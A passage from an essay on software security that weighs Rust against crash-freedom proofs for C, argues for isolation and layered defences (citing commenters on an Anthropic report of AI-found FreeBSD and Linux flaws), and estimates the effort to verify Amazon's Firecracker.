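Memory-safe languages prevent nearly the same memory errors as crash-freedom proofs. The compiler checks each new version automatically, and the protection isn't limited to particular entry points, so for new code Rust is usually a better choice than a crash-freedom proof for C. AI is also making it easier to rewrite old programs, though the new version may behave differently in ways that users notice. A proof rules out crashes, which Rust doesn't, and it can leave the old code in place, which suits a C library that thousands of programs depend on.

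Isolation limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, and even from malicious components. If the accounting firm's unpacking program can write to only one folder and can't contact other computers, an attacker who takes it over gains little. Aviatrix argues that almost every attack needs an outgoing connection at some stage, to fetch tools or contact the attacker, so blocking unexpected connections would disrupt most attacks. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

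Layered defences also seem to make attacks by AI harder. In an online discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a commenter notes that Anthropic got a remote attack to work against the FreeBSD operating system but not against Linux, and credited Linux's layers of protection. Another commenter points out that an Anthropic researcher had separately presented a remotely exploitable Linux flaw, so those layers don't make Linux safe.

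Isolation is only as good as the software that enforces it, so verifying that software is the best way to combine proof with isolation. Firecracker, the program Amazon uses to keep its cloud customers' code apart, has about 50,000 lines. By the formula above, verifying it by hand would take 200 person-years, or two if AI made the work a hundred times as fast. A single proof could then limit the damage from flaws in millions of unverified programs. It couldn't protect the data that each program needs for its own work, so an attacker who took over a payroll program could still read everyone's salary.
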